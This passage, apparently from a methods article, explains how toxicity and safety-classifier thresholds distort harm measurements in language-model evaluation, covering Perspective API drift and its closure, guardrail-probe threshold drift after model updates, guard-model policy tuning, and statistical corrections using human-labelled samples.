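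The number of continuations also affects the results. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, keeps Perspective and the 0.5 threshold but uses 10 continuations. The same 2% error rate would give an 18% chance of at least one false flag, so the toxicity probabilities from the two benchmarks aren't comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also reports average toxicity, which doesn't rise just because a model gets more attempts.

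#### What the 0.5 threshold means

Gehman and colleagues interpret Perspective's score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrated it. But Jigsaw's normalization means that if one continuation in ten is toxic, a continuation that scores exactly 0.5 has only a 10% chance of being toxic.

The researchers also rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65. These samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective was less reliable on the machine-written text it was supposed to grade.

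In one of their experiments, they prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanity and slurs. This reduced its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, so Perspective was evidently reacting to more than the listed words. The experiment can't show how much of the small improvement came from less harmful content and how much came from the same content in milder words. An evaluation of sexual content would have the same difficulty with any safety method that teaches a model to avoid explicit terms.

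### When the classifier changes

A threshold can also become outdated when the classifier changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although the counts in their table fall by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

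The retraining also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 37 language models at the time. HELM gave each model 1,000 of the prompts, collected five continuations for each, and reported the share that Perspective scored as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations, that share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. The least toxic models hardly moved, but OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd (1st is the least toxic) as its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

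HELM had been comparing some models scored by an old version of the Perspective classifier with others scored by a newer one. Rescoring did not change the results of models HELM had added recently, because a recent version had already scored them. Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. Rescoring one method only months after its publication lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%.

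A new version of the classifier could change how models rank against each other, even if it ranked all the texts in the same order as before and HELM rescored everything. Suppose 8% of one model's responses score between 0.5 and 0.7 and another 2% score higher, while a second model's shares are 1% and 5%. The first model looks worse at a threshold of 0.5 (10% against 6%), but the second looks worse at 0.7 (5% against 2%). An update that lowers all the scores has the same effect as raising the threshold.

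#### Frozen thresholds after an update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this kind of drift in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state instead of the text. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with another version without changing the probe or threshold.

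In the largest change, the probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update, and its true positive rate rose from about 40% to 79%. Its ranking of prompts barely changed. It scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 91.7% of the time before the update and 91.1% after. If one prompt in ten were harmful, the probe would have flagged about 5% of prompts before the update and about 22% of the same prompts after.

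Updates can also make a filter too lenient. When one chat version of Mistral 7B was updated to the next, the probe's true positive rate fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost the same ranking.

The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the study's first phase, which mostly replaced a base model with its chat version. In the second phase, which mostly covered updates between chat models, the rate doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. Large drift is therefore far from certain after a routine update, but checking only the ranking would miss it when it happens.

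This failure is the reverse of a ranking error and much easier to fix. In all nine tests of the first phase, Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels. The study tested probes rather than toxicity classifiers, but any frozen threshold can fail this way if an update shifts the scores.

### When the policy changes

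The right threshold also depends on what a platform allows. Ding and colleagues point out that X permits consensual adult sexual content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. A single classifier could serve both platforms with different thresholds only if its scores rose with the severity of the content.

The table gives their results as F1 scores on prompts under three policies, with and without a threshold tuned for each policy on separate labelled examples.

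| Guard model | Strict policy | Moderate policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned threshold | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, own verdicts | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned threshold | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned threshold | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Tuning the threshold helps a developer who would otherwise use Qwen3Guard's strict mode under a lenient policy. But even after tuning, Qwen3Guard is 11 points behind FlexGuard, which was trained on severity ratings. Both models' thresholds were chosen for that policy, so most of the remaining gap must come from how they rank the prompts.

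Llama Guard 3's improvement under the strict policy probably isn't real. Half the prompts are unsafe under that policy, so a classifier that flags every prompt has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. The tuned threshold was apparently so low that the model flagged all or nearly all of the prompts. An evaluator who reports only F1 could mistake this for better classification.

Ding and colleagues don't report separate results for the 130 sexual prompts among the 2,000 test prompts, so a threshold that works well across all seven risk categories could still be a poor choice for sexual content.

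### The closure of Perspective

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old text whenever they compare it with new results. Researchers won't be able to do this with Perspective after it closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in Jigsaw's mission.

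Many published results depend on Perspective. Of the 241 papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun it to check these papers' scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the evidence. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. They can then run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

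The archive can't score a new model's responses, and it doesn't provide a reliable way to convert another classifier's scores into Perspective's. A conversion curve can match the two scales on average, but it keeps the new classifier's ranking, so the converted scores will still disagree with Perspective's if the two classifiers rank sexual prompts differently.

Switching to another online service could also repeat the problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" endpoint name can change. For new projects, they recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should also publish its settings and instructions.

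### Where a fixed threshold is still useful

A fixed threshold works well for triage, which means deciding what people should review first. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. Moderators can then find 90 of the 100 harmful messages by reading 288 messages instead of 10,000, dismissing the 198 false alarms as they go. But they never see the messages the classifier misses, and if harmful requests in mild language tend to score near 0, the classifier will keep missing them.

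Fixed thresholds can also show large trends if the classifier and the style of the text change little. At a steady TPR of 50%, the observed rate understates the amount of harm but still shows whether it is rising. A change in wording can hide the trend by lowering the TPR. If the true rate rises from 5% to 9% while the TPR falls from 90% to 50%, the observed rate goes from 6.4% to 6.3%.

The range of plausible error rates gives a rough test of whether a difference between models is real. Subtracting the false positive rate from the observed rate leaves π × (TPR − FPR), where π is the true rate of harmful outputs. For models A and B, TPR − FPR was 0.88 for blunt text and 0.48 for euphemistic text, so if the models were equally harmful, wording alone could make one's adjusted rate at most about 1.8 times the other's. A tenfold difference would therefore have to be mostly real, while a 30% difference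 could come entirely from wording.

Using the same classifier for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the classifier may recognize harmful content more easily in one model's writing than in another's. LMSYS-Chat-1M defends its comparison of models on the grounds that one classifier labelled all the messages, so a model-specific detector can't distort the results. Using one classifier does avoid the mistake HELM made with different versions, but it doesn't remove this possible bias.

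The share of texts a classifier flags is also a poor estimate of how much harmful content a dataset contains. Zheng and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation endpoint may have low recall, and they expect LMSYS-Chat-1M to contain more harmful content than the endpoint flagged. The true number of harmful texts equals the number flagged times precision divided by recall. On ToxicChat, this gives about seven toxic prompts for every one the endpoint flagged.

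### How evaluators can reduce the errors

The most useful step is to have people label a random sample of each model's responses, including those with low scores. An evaluator can then combine the labels with the classifier's flags:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose 10% of model B's 10,000 responses are harmful and the classifier flags 6.8%. In a random sample of 500, people judge 10.2% harmful and the classifier flags 7.2%. The estimate is 10.2 + (6.8 − 7.2), or 9.8%, close to the true rate. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. It needs a labelled sample from each model, but it doesn't assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for every model. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version remained reliable when the correction that assumes shared error rates failed.

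Overall agreement with human labels is a weaker check. Yue and Vance prove that a classifier with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could still have produced results anywhere from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity with reply depth. Evaluators therefore need error rates for each group they want to compare. For sexual content, the groups would include blunt and euphemistic wording, fictional and medical framing, and each category the classifier scores separately.

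Reporting results at several thresholds takes little extra work once the scores exist. If model A looks worse than model B at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. But this check can't detect errors in how the classifier ranks texts. If model B's outputs are more euphemistic, a classifier that consistently gives euphemistic text low scores can make model B look better at every threshold.

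A second classifier can reveal some of these errors if it relies on different cues. If each classifier catches half of the euphemistic responses and their misses are independent, flagging every response that either one flags would catch 75% of them, but it would also roughly double a false positive rate of 2%. It may be better to send only the responses on which the classifiers disagree to human reviewers. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of unflagged responses for harmful text that both classifiers missed. Even if they read 300 and find nothing harmful, the true rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 1%.

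Evaluators should also save the responses along with their scores, the scoring date and the classifier's version, so that others can rescore everything. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that maintainers rescore a fixed set of control texts with each addition. If the control scores change, every earlier model's responses need rescoring.

Measuring error rates by wording takes more work than the other steps. Estimating a TPR near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 harmful responses, so covering two models and two styles of wording takes nearly 400. If only 10% of responses are harmful, evaluators would need to label a random sample of about 4,000 to find that many. They can label fewer if they oversample responses that are likely to be harmful or hard to classify, record each response's chance of selection, and weight the results accordingly.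 Yue and Vance used a method of this kind on the news comments and ruled out Haiku's false trend with 1,000 human labels.
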